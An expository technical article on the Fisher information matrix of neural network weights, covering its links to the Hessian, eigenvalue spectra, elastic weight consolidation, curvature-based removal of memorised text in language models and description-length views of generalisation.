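# Fisher information of neural network weights: parameter sensitivity and generalisation bounds

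## The Fisher information matrix and the question of generalisation

In statistics, the Fisher information matrix measures how much information an observation provides about a model's unknown parameters. A neural network's parameters are its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the matrix measures how much the network's predictions change when the weights move slightly in a given direction. This sensitivity varies enormously with direction, so a tiny change to one combination of weights can ruin the predictions while a large change to another barely affects them.

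*Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial on one of the best-known ways of approximating the Fisher information matrix, lists the matrix's uses in optimisation, Bayesian deep learning, model pruning, model merging and influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction. The matrix is also used to study whether a network's sensitivity to its weights helps to explain generalisation, meaning why it performs well on data outside its training set, but this use is less settled.

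The generalisation gap is the expected loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data, where the loss measures how bad the predictions are. If the loss is the error rate, a classifier that mislabels 1 per cent of its training images and 6 per cent of new ones has a gap of five percentage points. For a well-specified least-squares model, classical statistics estimates the gap as d/N, the number of parameters divided by the number of training examples. *On the interplay between noise and curvature* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2020) identifies this estimate as the Akaike information criterion and notes that the number of parameters predicts the gap poorly when the model's assumptions fail. The assumptions fail badly for neural networks. With 10 million weights and 50,000 examples, the formula gives a gap of 200 nats per example (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44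 bits), but a classifier that guesses uniformly among ten classes has a loss of only 2.3 nats. An obvious fix is to count only the weights that the data determine, and the Fisher matrix is the standard way to identify them.

### Origins

Fisher (1925), in *Theory of statistical estimation*, discussed the amount of information in a single observation, by which he meant information about the parameters of the underlying distribution (*Extension of information geometry for modelling non-statistical systems*, 2015). *Cramér-Rao Lower Bound and Information Geometry* (Nielsen, 2013) recounts how C. R. Rao proved in 1945 that this information limits the precision of any unbiased estimate, and in the same paper used the matrix to measure distance between neighbouring probability distributions. It adds that Harald Cramér published the same limit in 1946 and that Nikolai Chentsov later proved the Fisher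 matrix to be the only such measure, up to a constant factor, with the right invariance. The geometric approach grew into a field, information geometry, and *Optimal Projection Filters* (2022) counts Shun'ichi Amari's 1985 work among its key early references. Amari later applied the geometry to the training of neural networks. In 1992 David MacKay, working on Bayesian methods for small networks, used the curvature of the loss to estimate how many weights the data had determined. A year later, Hinton and van Camp argued in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* that networks generalise well if the weights contain much less information than the training outputs, and they controlled that amount by adding Gaussian noise to the weights. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber made a related case in 1997 for "flat minima", solutions whose weights need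 only low precision. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, cite both works for the observation that some weights can be perturbed with little increase in loss.

### From a network to a matrix

A neural network with weights w defines a conditional distribution p_w(y|x), the probability of the label y given the input x. A classifier outputs this distribution directly, as a probability for each class. For a regression network, we can treat the output as the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance. Training minimises the average of −log p_w(y|x), which is the cross-entropy loss for a classifier and, for a regression network with variance 1, half the mean squared error plus a constant.

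The score is the gradient of log p_w(y|x) with respect to the weights. It has d entries, one for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which the log-probability of that label rises as the weight increases. The Fisher information matrix F is the expected outer product of the score with itself:

F = E_x E_{y ~ p_w(y|x)} [ ∇ log p_w(y|x) ∇ log p_w(y|x)^T ]

The Fisher information matrix is an average of d-by-d matrices, each of which is the score multiplied by its transpose. The score is computed for an input x and a label y drawn at random from the network's own predicted probabilities. The average runs over many labels and over the inputs, which in practice are the training inputs. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) sums over the N examples instead of averaging, so the entries of its matrices are N times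 larger. For a network with 10 million weights, the matrix has 100 trillion entries, which is why nobody stores it whole.

As Achille and colleagues point out, F depends on the data distribution only through the inputs, because the labels used to compute it come from the model. Shuffling the observed labels in the training set while holding the weights fixed therefore leaves F unchanged. The observed labels affect F only indirectly, since training on different labels leads to different weights. At any given setting of the weights, F measures how strongly the predictions respond to a change in the weights, but not whether the predictions are correct.

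The score averages to zero over labels drawn from the model, because the label probabilities sum to 1 for any weights and the derivative of that sum equals the average score. Differentiating a second time shows that F equals minus the expected matrix of second derivatives of log p_w(y|x), again with labels drawn from the model. F therefore describes both the spread of the gradients and the average curvature of the log-likelihood.

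### The cost of a small move

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures in nats how far one probability distribution is from another. KL(p || q) is the average, over outcomes drawn from p, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of p's probability to q's. It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it usually changes if p and q swap places. If p is a fair coin and q is a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.0204 nats.

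Now move the weights from w to w + dw and ask how far the predictions have moved. A Taylor expansion of the new log-probability has a constant term, a term linear in dw whose coefficient is the score, and a quadratic term:

log p_{w+dw}(y|x) ≈ log p_w(y|x) + ∇ log p_w(y|x)^T dw + (1/2) dw^T [∇² log p_w(y|x)] dw

Subtract this from log p_w(y|x) and average over labels from p_w. The constant cancels and the linear term disappears, because the score averages to zero. In the quadratic term the average of the second derivatives is −F, and so

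E_x KL( p_w || p_{w+dw} ) ≈ (1/2) dw^T F dw

with an error of third order in dw. The coin provides a check. The Fisher information about the probability of heads is 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4 for a fair coin, and a move of 0.1 should then cost (1/2) × 4 × 0.01 = 0.02 nats, against the exact 0.0204.

Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, derives the same expansion with the two distributions in the opposite order and gets the same quadratic term, so the asymmetry of the KL divergence does not matter for small changes in the weights. Achille and colleagues print the expansion without the factor of one half. This omission does not affect which directions are sensitive, but it doubles the calculated KL divergence in nats, which matters when that value enters a bound on test error.

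If dw points along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue f_i and has length r, the formula reduces to f_i r²/2. Each eigenvalue therefore determines how fast this value grows with the squared distance moved along its eigenvector.

### A worked example with two weights

One example is the linear model y = w1 x1 + w2 x2 + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance 1 and the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero. The first input has variance 1 and the second has variance 0.0001. The score is the noise multiplied by the input vector x. The squared noise averages to 1, so F is the average of x x^T, a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.0001.

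Fisher information from independent examples adds, so N = 10,000 examples give a total of NF, with diagonal entries 10,000 and 1. By the Cramér-Rao bound (Rao, 1945), the covariance matrix of any unbiased estimator is at least the inverse of NF, meaning that subtracting this inverse from the covariance matrix leaves no negative eigenvalues. The inverse has diagonal entries 0.0001 and 1. Taking square roots, the standard errors of any unbiased estimator are at least 0.01 for w1 and 1 for w2. Ordinary least squares attains both limits if the sample's inputs have exactly the stated variances.

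Nielsen sets out the conditions for the bound. The set of possible outcomes must not depend on the parameters, and the density must be differentiable in the parameters, with the derivative allowed to move inside the integral. The matrix form also requires F to be invertible, but a neural network's F usually is not, because it has zero eigenvalues.

The KL formula shows the same difference in nats. Moving w1 by 0.1 produces a KL divergence of 0.005 nats per example, or 50 nats over all 10,000 examples, which is overwhelming evidence against the move. Moving w2 by the same amount produces 0.0000005 nats per example, or 0.005 nats over the data set, which is practically no evidence. For either weight, a move of one standard error produces a divergence of half a nat over the data set.

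In plain least squares, the generalisation gap on fresh outcomes at the same inputs is d/N = 2/10,000 = 0.0002 nats, and each weight contributes half of it, even though w2 is so badly determined. The error in w2 is a hundred times larger than the error in w1, but the predictions are a hundred times less sensitive to it, so the two effects cancel. A small eigenvalue lowers the gap only when something besides the data, such as a prior or a penalty on large weights, restricts the weight to a range much narrower than its standard error. If w2 could only lie within 0.1 of zero, fitting it to noise would add almost nothing to the gap. Every argument from small Fisher eigenvalues to good generalisation needs some restriction of this kind.

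### The Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix

Much of the literature on generalisation works with a different matrix, the Hessian H, which contains the second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to the weights. Its link with F comes from the chain rule. Write z for the network's raw outputs on an input and J for the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. The second derivatives of the loss on one example then split into two parts:

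J^T (second derivatives of the loss in z) J + Σ_j (slope of the loss in z_j) × (second derivatives of z_j in the weights)

The first part, averaged over examples, is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix. It is also the Hessian of the loss when the network is replaced by its linear approximation around the current weights.

For the two most common losses, the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix is exactly F. Dangel and colleagues work through both cases. For each input, the matrix has the form J^T H J, where J is the Jacobian of the network's outputs z with respect to the weights and H contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to z. With half the squared error, H is the identity matrix. With softmax and cross-entropy, H is diag(σ) − σσ^T, where σ is the vector of predicted class probabilities. F has the same form, except that H is averaged over labels generated by the model. This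 averaging changes nothing here because H does not depend on the label in either case. Martens proves that the two matrices are equal for all exponential-family output distributions, provided the network's outputs are the natural parameters.

Under that proviso, the softmax has to belong to the loss and not to the network, because otherwise the linear approximation covers more of the computation and produces a different matrix. If a regression network also predicts the logarithm of its own noise variance, the loss is no longer convex in the outputs, so the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix has no valid definition, while F still exists and still has no negative eigenvalues.

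Where the identity holds, and with F averaged over the training inputs, the split reads

H = F + average over examples of Σ_j r_j ∇² z_j

where r_j is the slope of the loss in output j. This slope is the residual: prediction minus target for squared error, predicted probability minus the 0-or-1 label for softmax. Kunstner and colleagues bound the second term by the size of the residuals times a constant for how sharply the outputs curve, so H approaches F as the fit becomes perfect. The term can also vanish with a mediocre fit. If the model's mean prediction is right for every input, the residuals are pure noise and average out over a large sample.

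A network with one hidden unit shows how the Hessian H and the Fisher matrix F can differ. Let the output be w2 × max(0, w1 x), with a single training example x = 1 and target 1. At w1 = w2 = 1 the fit is perfect, and every entry of both H and F is 1. At w1 = w2 = 0.5 the output is 0.25 and the residual is −0.75. Every entry of F is now 0.25, but the off-diagonal entries of H are −0.5, and its eigenvalues are 0.75 and −0.25. F can never have a negative eigenvalue. The example contradicts Martens's remark that the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix coincide for networks with piecewise linear units like this one. Although each unit is piecewise linear in its input, the output contains the product of w1 and w2, which has curvature.

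With softmax, small residuals do not guarantee that F closely approximates H in relative terms. In a two-class problem where the correct class has probability p, the residual has size 1 − p and the loss contributes a factor p(1 − p) to F. As p approaches 1, both parts of H shrink at the same rate, so the absolute difference between H and F goes to zero, but the relative difference need not.

### Gradients with real labels

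The third matrix in this literature is the gradient second moment C. Like F, it is the average outer product of the per-example loss gradient with itself, but the labels come from the true data distribution instead of the model. Replacing that distribution with the training set gives the empirical Fisher, an estimate of C.

| Matrix | What one averages | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| F, Fisher information | Outer product of gradients | The model's predictions |
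| H, Hessian | Second derivatives of the loss | The training set |
| C, gradient second moment | Outer product of gradients | The true data distribution |
| Empirical Fisher | Outer product of gradients | The training set |

Thomas and colleagues describe F and H as curvature matrices and C as a noise matrix that measures how much the gradient depends on the particular example. The three matrices are equal if the model's distribution equals the data distribution (with H averaged over that distribution too). They also bound the squared distances between the matrices by constants times the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions. These bounds can be weak even when the average loss is small, because a single example to which the model gives far too low a probability can make the divergence huge.

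These matrices can differ when a model assumes the wrong noise variance. For example, a model might estimate the mean of some numbers by assuming Gaussian noise of variance 1 when the variance is really 4. At the true mean, F and H both equal 1 but C equals 4, and more data will not change that. In the two-input regression above, the assumed noise is correct, so C equals F at the true weights.

The empirical Fisher uses the training labels rather than labels drawn from the model, so Kunstner and colleagues stress that, despite its name, it is not a sample estimate of F. The two matrices approach each other only if the model can represent the true distribution and has seen enough data for its capacity, which they think unlikely in practice. Statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for what machine-learning papers call F, because the inputs come from a sample. Which matrix to use is still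 an open question. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions, compares K-FAC, which replaces the Hessian with F, and TrackStar, which uses the empirical Fisher.

### From sensitivity to a guarantee

A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on the loss on new data, usually one that holds with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent, over the random draw of the training set. A bound is vacuous if the limit is trivially true, such as an error rate of at most 100 per cent. A held-out test set measures performance more directly, but a bound can link a small gap between training loss and loss on new data to some property of the training procedure or the resulting weights.

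F alone cannot supply such a theorem, because it describes one set of trained weights, whereas the gap depends on how closely those weights follow the peculiarities of one particular sample. The mutual information I(w;S) measures that dependence. It is how much information the learned weights contain about the training set S, averaged over training sets, and it equals the average KL divergence from the overall distribution of learned weights to their distribution given S. Mutual information is high for a procedure that copies its training set into the weights and zero for one that ignores its data, in which case the average gap is also zero, however poor the predictions.

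Achille and colleagues note that mutual information bears on generalisation but cannot be computed from a single data set, because it averages over hypothetical training sets. Fisher information can be computed from one data set, though it does not directly inform generalisation. Adding noise to the trained weights, as Hinton and van Camp did, connects the two. F determines how much noise can be added in each direction before the predictions get worse, and weights that can be noisier take fewer nats to describe.

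## Which combinations of weights the data constrain

In a typical large network, a few eigenvalues of F are very large and nearly all the rest are close to zero. Researchers call the directions with large eigenvalues stiff, because moving the weights along them changes the predictions. They call the directions with very small eigenvalues sloppy. Some of the zeros follow from counting, and the other small eigenvalues depend on the network's architecture and the data.

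### Counting the constrained directions

Written out for a softmax classifier with K classes, the Gauss-Newton form of F from the previous section is

F = (1/N) Σ_n J_n^T [diag(p_n) − p_n p_n^T] J_n

Here J_n is the K-by-d Jacobian on example n, and p_n is the vector of predicted probabilities. The matrix in brackets has K rows but rank at most K − 1, because adding the same constant to every raw output leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Each example therefore contributes a matrix of rank at most K − 1, as *Model-centric Data Manifold* (2021) notes. The rank of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the ranks, so F has rank at most N(K − 1). Sun (2026) obtains the same limit in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*.

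With 50,000 training images in ten classes, F has at most 450,000 nonzero eigenvalues. A network with 10 million weights therefore has at least 9.55 million independent directions along which its predictions on the training set do not change to first order.

These directions are free only for the training inputs. A new image has its own matrix J, so a change in the weights that leaves all 50,000 training predictions the same can still change the prediction on the new image. The training data do not determine the weights along such a direction, so their values there depend on the initial weights, the optimiser or a penalty.

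For large language models, counting examples and outputs gives no useful limit on the rank of the Fisher matrix. Every predicted token is an example and K is the vocabulary size, so 20 million tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 give a limit of about 2 trillion, far above the 7 billion weights of a mid-sized model. If most eigenvalues of such a model's Fisher matrix are small, this limit cannot be the reason.

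### Random wide networks

One reason is the network's width. *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2019) derives the mean, variance and maximum of the eigenvalues for fully connected networks with random weights and biases. The width of each hidden layer is proportional to M, the weights are independent Gaussians with variance of order 1/M, and the outputs are linear with Gaussian noise. As M grows, the mean eigenvalue shrinks like 1/M and the largest grows like M, so at a width of 1,000 the largest is on the order of a million times the mean. The number of eigenvalues above any fixed threshold grows no faster than M, while the number of weights grows like M².

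The small mean comes from the chain rule. The derivative of an output with respect to one weight is the product of the activation entering that weight, of order 1, and the signal propagated back to it, of order 1/√M. The squared derivative is of order 1/M, and summing it over M² weights gives a trace of order M.

The largest eigenvalue is so large because the gradients for different inputs share a component that does not cancel when they are averaged. That one eigenvalue then makes up a fixed share of the trace, however wide the network is. The formulas also imply that, for a large sample, the squares of all the eigenvalues add up to K times the square of the largest, which is possible only if at least K eigenvalues are of order M.

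The proof treats the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, a standard shortcut in mean-field theory. Simulations with three kinds of unit matched the formulas closely. The largest eigenvalue also sets the learning rate above which gradient descent cannot converge. When Karakida and colleagues trained networks on the MNIST handwritten digits, the loss diverged at about the predicted rate. Networks with units such as tanh and no biases are an exception, because the common component of the gradients vanishes, and the leading term for the largest eigenvalue vanishes with it.

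The inputs in these theorems are Gaussian noise and the weights are untrained, so a spectrum with a few eigenvalues much larger than the rest is not evidence that a network has found structure in its data. The theorems don't determine how the small eigenvalues are distributed. That distribution depends on the data.

### Trained networks and sloppy data

An early study of small networks, *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016), found a few isolated eigenvalues that depended on the data and many at zero. Enlarging the network only increased the number at zero. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) examined a network of about 270,000 weights that classified its training data perfectly, so that H and F coincide. The number of stiff directions equalled the number of classes, which fits the K large eigenvalues of the random networks. During training, eigenvalues of moderate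 size moved into a long tail whose density falls like 1/f, so about as many lie between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1.

Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022), in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, traced this tail to the inputs. In typical classification data sets, the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix E[x x^T] dropped sharply at first, then many small ones spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over an exponentially large range. The eigenvalues of F and H for the trained networks followed the same pattern. For a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the paper plots the spectra of the inputs, the activations, F and H together on an axis covering ten powers of ten.

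They support the link with two inequalities. The first limits the trace:

tr F ≤ c · tr(E[x x^T]) · (Π_j ||w_j||²) · (Σ_j 1/||w_j||²)

where w_j stands for the weights of layer j and c is a constant. The same limit holds for tr H. Multiplied out, the right-hand side has one term per layer, equal to the total size of the inputs times the squared norms of all the other layers. This restricts the sum of the eigenvalues but not their shape, and a perfectly flat spectrum could satisfy it.

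The second inequality concerns the shape of the eigenvalue spectrum. The gradient of an output with respect to one layer's weight matrix is the outer product of a backpropagated signal δ and the layer's input h, so the matching block of second moments is E[δδ^T ⊗ hh^T]. The matrix δδ^T is at most |δ|² times the identity, and the norms of the later layers limit |δ|². The eigenvalues of the block are therefore at most a constant times those of E[hh^T], each repeated once per output unit. In the first layer h is the image, so if most combinations of pixels barely vary, most of that layer's eigenvalues must be small. The same argument applies to deeper layers only if their activations are also sloppy, which Yang and colleagues observed in their CIFAR-10 network. The inequality covers one layer at a time, and because it is only an upper limit, it can explain the small eigenvalues but not the few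 large ones.

Networks trained on unusual data sets with non-sloppy inputs did not have these spectra, and they generalised poorly. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that sloppy inputs help deep networks generalise, and they base a PAC-Bayes bound on the idea. The contrast is suggestive, but changing the inputs also changes the difficulty of the task. If every combination of inputs varies equally, no learning method has a small set of dominant combinations to exploit, whatever its Fisher matrix looks like.

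### Why sloppy directions stay where they started

Linear models allow a cleaner test because they can be solved exactly. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, studied linear regression trained by gradient descent with more weights than examples. For squared error, F is E[x x^T], and each step of size α multiplies the remaining error along the i-th eigenvector by 1 − αf_i, where f_i is the corresponding eigenvalue. The weights therefore converge almost at once along stiff directions, where f_i is large, and hardly move along sloppy ones, where it is small.

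Suppose the eigenvalues are f_i = e^{−(i−1)/2}, so that each is about 61 per cent of the one before, and α is 0.5. After 1,000 steps, the error has shrunk by a factor of e or more along only 13 directions. After 10,000 steps, it has done so along 18, so ten times as much training adds five directions, however many thousand weights the model has.

In the two-weight regression of the previous section, only the data restricted the sloppy weight. Gradient descent from small initial weights also restricts it, at least while training is short compared with 1/(αf_i).

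Mao and colleagues measure a related quantity, the number of dimensions that training runs explore in the space of predictions. This number is small when the input eigenvalues decay fast, when the true weights are large compared with the random initial weights, and when training is short. They also found sloppy spectra in data other than photographs, such as embeddings of Wikipedia text and spectrograms of bird sounds.

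Sloppy inputs seem to be a sufficient cause of small Fisher eigenvalues in the layers they reach, but not the only one. Mao and colleagues themselves give the example of a model with a single input, which cannot have a sloppy correlation matrix. Its Fisher eigenvalues still decay geometrically if its output is a smooth enough function of that input. The term "sloppy" comes from systems biology, where the decay comes from the models rather than the data. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) reports experments with synthetic 200-dimensional inputs in which training runs stayed in a low-dimensional set of predictions whether or not the inputs were sloppy.

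### Scoring weights one at a time

If some weights barely matter to a task, a network should be able to reuse them for another. Networks trained on one task and then on a second usually lose the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation, which trains on task B with an added penalty:

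L(w) = L_B(w) + (γ/2) Σ_i F_ii (w_i − w*_i)²

Here w* is the set of weights after task A, F_ii is the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix for task A, and γ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty pulls each weight towards its old value, and pulls harder where the old predictions are more sensitive to that weight. It has a Bayesian derivation, which approximates the posterior after task A by a Gaussian centred on w* with precisions proportional to the F_ii, then uses that Gaussian as the prior for task B.

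The experiments on MNIST made each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a fixed way. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalising changes to all weights equally preserved task A better but left too little freedom to learn task B. Weighting each weight's penalty by its Fisher information F_ii allowed the network to learn task B while retaining task A. On sequences of ten Atari games, with each game's score capped at 1, plain training never reached a total of 1. The agent trained with the F_ii-weighted penalty learned several games, though it fell short of ten separately trained networks.

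Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested the importance scores by adding noise to the weights of an agent trained on a single game. Noise shaped by the inverse of the Fisher diagonal reduced the agent's performance less than uniform noise did, so the scores carry some information about which weights matter. But noise confined to the null space of F, which should have had no effect, was as harmful as the inverse-Fisher noise. They conclude that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant. This is to be expected, because F describes only the effects of small changes to the weights, and only on the inputs used to compute it.

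Keeping only the diagonal of F causes a separate problem, which the one-hidden-unit network from the previous section illustrates. Its output is w1 × w2, and at its perfect fit, w1 = w2 = 1, every entry of F is 1.

| Move | Output | Actual KL divergence (nats) | Diagonal estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights up by 0.1 | 1.21 | 0.022 | 0.01 |
| One up by 0.1, the other down by 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

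The diagonal approximation of the Fisher matrix gives the harmful move half the penalty it should have and the harmless move a penalty 200 times too large. The underestimate grows with the number of weights involved. If 100 weights affect an output in the same way, the full matrix gives a penalty 100 times the diagonal estimate for moving them all together. Elastic weight consolidation uses the diagonal, so it protects individual weights even though the data constrain combinations of them.

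*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) replaces the diagonal with an approximation that keeps a single direction, for image generators called diffusion models. The original derivation of the penalty covers two tasks, and *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), a review, reports that its use for longer sequences of tasks is in dispute.

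### The rise and fall of the trace

F changes throughout training, and its trace, which equals the average squared length of the score, is the easiest part to follow. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tracked the trace in image classifiers while studying an analogue of childhood cataracts. They blurred the CIFAR-10 images at the start of training, then used sharp ones for 160 more epochs (passes through the data). If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never recovered, and its final error was up to three times that of a network trained normally. Flipping the images upside down for the same period did no lasting harm, and replacing them with white noise did less harm than blurring them.

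In a network trained without blur, the trace of F rose steeply at first, then fell once test accuracy began to level off, even though accuracy kept improving slowly. Temporary blur did the most lasting damage in the epochs when the trace was highest. The gradients computed with the true labels showed no such pattern, so in this case the difference between F and the empirical Fisher matters in practice.

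Normal training concentrated the Fisher information in the middle layers. Training on blurred images for 100 epochs shifted it towards the top layers, and much of it stayed there after training switched to sharp images.

Achille and colleagues interpret the falling trace as forgetting, in which the network first memorises, then discards information it does not need. Part of the fall may instead come from the classifier's growing confidence. According to Sun's analysis, the eigenvalues of the bracketed matrix diag(p) − pp^T sum to 1 − |p|². With ten classes, this sum is 0.9 for a uniform guess, but only 0.02 once one class has a probability of 0.99. As a classifier grows confident, the trace therefore falls unless the derivatives of its outputs grow enough to compensate, whether or not the weights have lost any information about the data.

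The trace is also a poor guide to how many directions the data constrain, because a few stiff directions can account for most of it. However, the experimenters checked the log-determinant of an approximate F, which is more sensitive to small eigenvalues, and saw the same rise and fall. On generalisation, they suggest that the low curvature at the end may be a by-product of good learning rather than its cause, because performance was mostly settled during the early sensitive phase.

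In *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, Achille and colleagues later found that the final trace on CIFAR-10 was much lower for networks trained with small batches, and lower for networks that had learned fewer of the ten classes. A measure of how much a network has learned should at least produce the second result.

### Memorised text and low curvature

Experiments on language models suggest that sloppy directions can hold something of value. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) decomposed weight matrices from the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, a language model with public training data. They worked on the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and approximated each matrix's block of F with K-FAC, which builds the approximation from one small matrix of input activations and one of output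 gradients. Each eigenvector of the approximation is a rank-one weight matrix, so the original weights can be written as a sum of these components, ordered from high to low curvature.

In layers 23, 24 and 25 of 32, the researchers kept the components with the highest curvature, which together held 60 per cent of the total, and set the rest to zero. They then prompted the model with 64 tokens from passages it had memorised and checked whether it continued with the next 48 exactly. It did so for 99.9 per cent of the test passages before the edit and 3.4 per cent after. On famous historical quotations, which the researchers had not used to tune the edit, the rate fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. General language modelling got somewhat worse, with perplexity (lower is better) rising from 19.0 to 22.8.

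Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Ability | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model reproduced the original's reasoning exactly but then incorrectly added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220. The edit impaired recall of rare facts, such as who runs a given company, far more than recall of common ones.

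This is compatible with earlier work that found the loss to be unusually sharp around memorised examples, because F is an average. Suppose one passage in a million has a curvature of 10,000 along a direction that no other passage uses. The average curvature along that direction is 0.01, far below that of a direction along which every passage has a curvature of 1. Merullo and colleagues write that such individual directions largely cancel in the average, but contributions to F are never negative, so averaging only dilutes them.

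Summed over the million passages, the curvature along the memorised direction is still 10,000, so the training set does constrain that direction, though only through a single example. A bound on the generalisation gap has to include a penalty for this kind of dependence on one example. Whether the data constrain a direction depends on Nf_i, the curvature summed over all N examples, so a direction with a small average curvature f_i can still be constrained.

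The curvature edit locates the memorised text less precisely than one might infer from the recitation rates. A cruder edit, which truncates a matrix by its singular values and uses no curvature, cut recitation to 3.0 per cent on the passages and 17.5 per cent on the quotations, practically the same as the curvature edit. The advantage of curvature was clearer in an image classifier trained with some random labels. Both edits cut the memorised labels from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent, but the curvature edit restored the correct label for 66.5 per cent of those images, against 58.9 per cent for the cruder one.

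The edit also did not erase the text. Shifting the position of the prompt doubled the average length of the recited stretch, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, and Merullo and colleagues expect memorised data to resurface after further training. They leave open whether arithmetic failed because the model had memorised its sums or because exact calculation needs delicate, rarely used mechanisms. They chose the layers by searching for the edit that worked best. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, which attributes changes in the loss during training to individual parameters, and finds the lower layers of the Pythia models most involved in memorisation. Deleting components shows that recitation needs them, but not that the text is stored there.

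### Follow-up work in 2026

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the experiment at a scale small enough to compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR-10, trained a small residual network until it memorised them, and then kept only the top Fisher eigenvectors of one layer at a time. With about 45 eigenvectors of the first layer, accuracy on real images was close to its maximum, while accuracy on the noise images was below 30 per cent. The last layer showed no such separation between real and noise images.

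When 10 per cent of the real images were instead given wrong labels, the top eigenvectors for the network as a whole separated true labels from false ones only if F was computed from correctly labelled images. The dilution argument also fits these results less well. As it predicts, the noise images contributed mainly to the bottom of the first layer's spectrum, but mislabelled and correctly labelled images contributed in a constant ratio from top to bottom.

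Removing low-curvature components sometimes improved generalisation. In one case, a small transformer had learned to solve new regression problems, then lost some of that ability by memorising its training problems. Keeping only the top Fisher directions of one MLP layer closed about half the gap to the model's best earlier performance.

Bernstein and colleagues explain the gain with a linear model that has r informative features and m useless ones, which correlate with the label errors only by chance. Deleting the useless features after fitting lowers the expected squared error by the variance of the label noise times m/(N − r − m − 1). With N = 1,000, r = 10 and m = 200, the reduction is about a quarter of the noise variance. But an informative feature with low variance mixes with the useless ones in the spectrum and is deleted with them, so it is best to delete nothing if few labels are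 wrong.

This trade-off matters for methods that treat low-curvature directions as safe to change. *CurvDelta* (2026) confines new learning and unlearning to directions that K-FAC estimates to have low curvature, where a quadratic estimate guarantees little change in the behaviour to be preserved. The guarantee covers only an average over the preservation data, so an ability that few of those examples exercise, such as recalling a rare fact, could change a lot without moving the average much.

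## From sensitivity to a description length for the weights

The Fisher matrix can be used to calculate how many nats it takes to encode a network's weights in a message. The weights need many digits along stiff directions, where small changes strongly affect the network's output, and few or none along sloppy directions, where small changes have little effect. Adding up the nats over all directions gives a description length for the whole network.

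### Sending a noisy weight

Hinton and van Camp imagined a sender and a receiver who both have the training inputs, but only the sender has the correct outputs. The sender trains a network of an agreed architecture and sends its weights, followed by its error on each example, so that the receiver can reconstruct the outputs exactly. Under the minimum description length principle, the best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

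Suppose the sender and receiver code the weights with a zero-mean Gaussian, and the sender writes every weight to the same fine precision. The number of bits needed for each weight is then a constant plus a multiple of its square, so shortening the message amounts to training with weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights. Hinton and van Camp called the uniform precision "a terrible waste of bits", because a network can be described in far fewer bits if some of its weights can be imprecise.

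Their alternative replaces each weight with a Gaussian distribution Q, chosen after seeing the data, and codes it using a Gaussian P that the sender and receiver agree on in advance. The sender uses random bits to pick a precise value w from Q, then sends w to within a tiny tolerance t, which takes −log t − log P(w) nats. Once the receiver has the correct outputs, it can run the same training algorithm, arrive at the same Q and work out which random bits the sender used. The message has therefore also conveyed those bits, which amount to −log t − log Q(w) nats, so their length is subtracted from the total. The tolerance terms cancel, and the average net length is KL(Q || P).

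For example, let P have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, let Q have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, and let t be one millionth. Sending the value takes 14.7 nats on average, of which 10.6 are recovered, leaving 4.1 nats, or about 6 bits. More noise shortens the weight's description further, but it also makes the network's errors larger, so they take more nats to send.

### Information in the weights

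Achille and colleagues turned this trade-off into a definition. With L(w) for the average training loss, the cost of a distribution Q over the weights is

C_β(Q) = E_{w ~ Q}[ N L(w) ] + β KL(Q || P)

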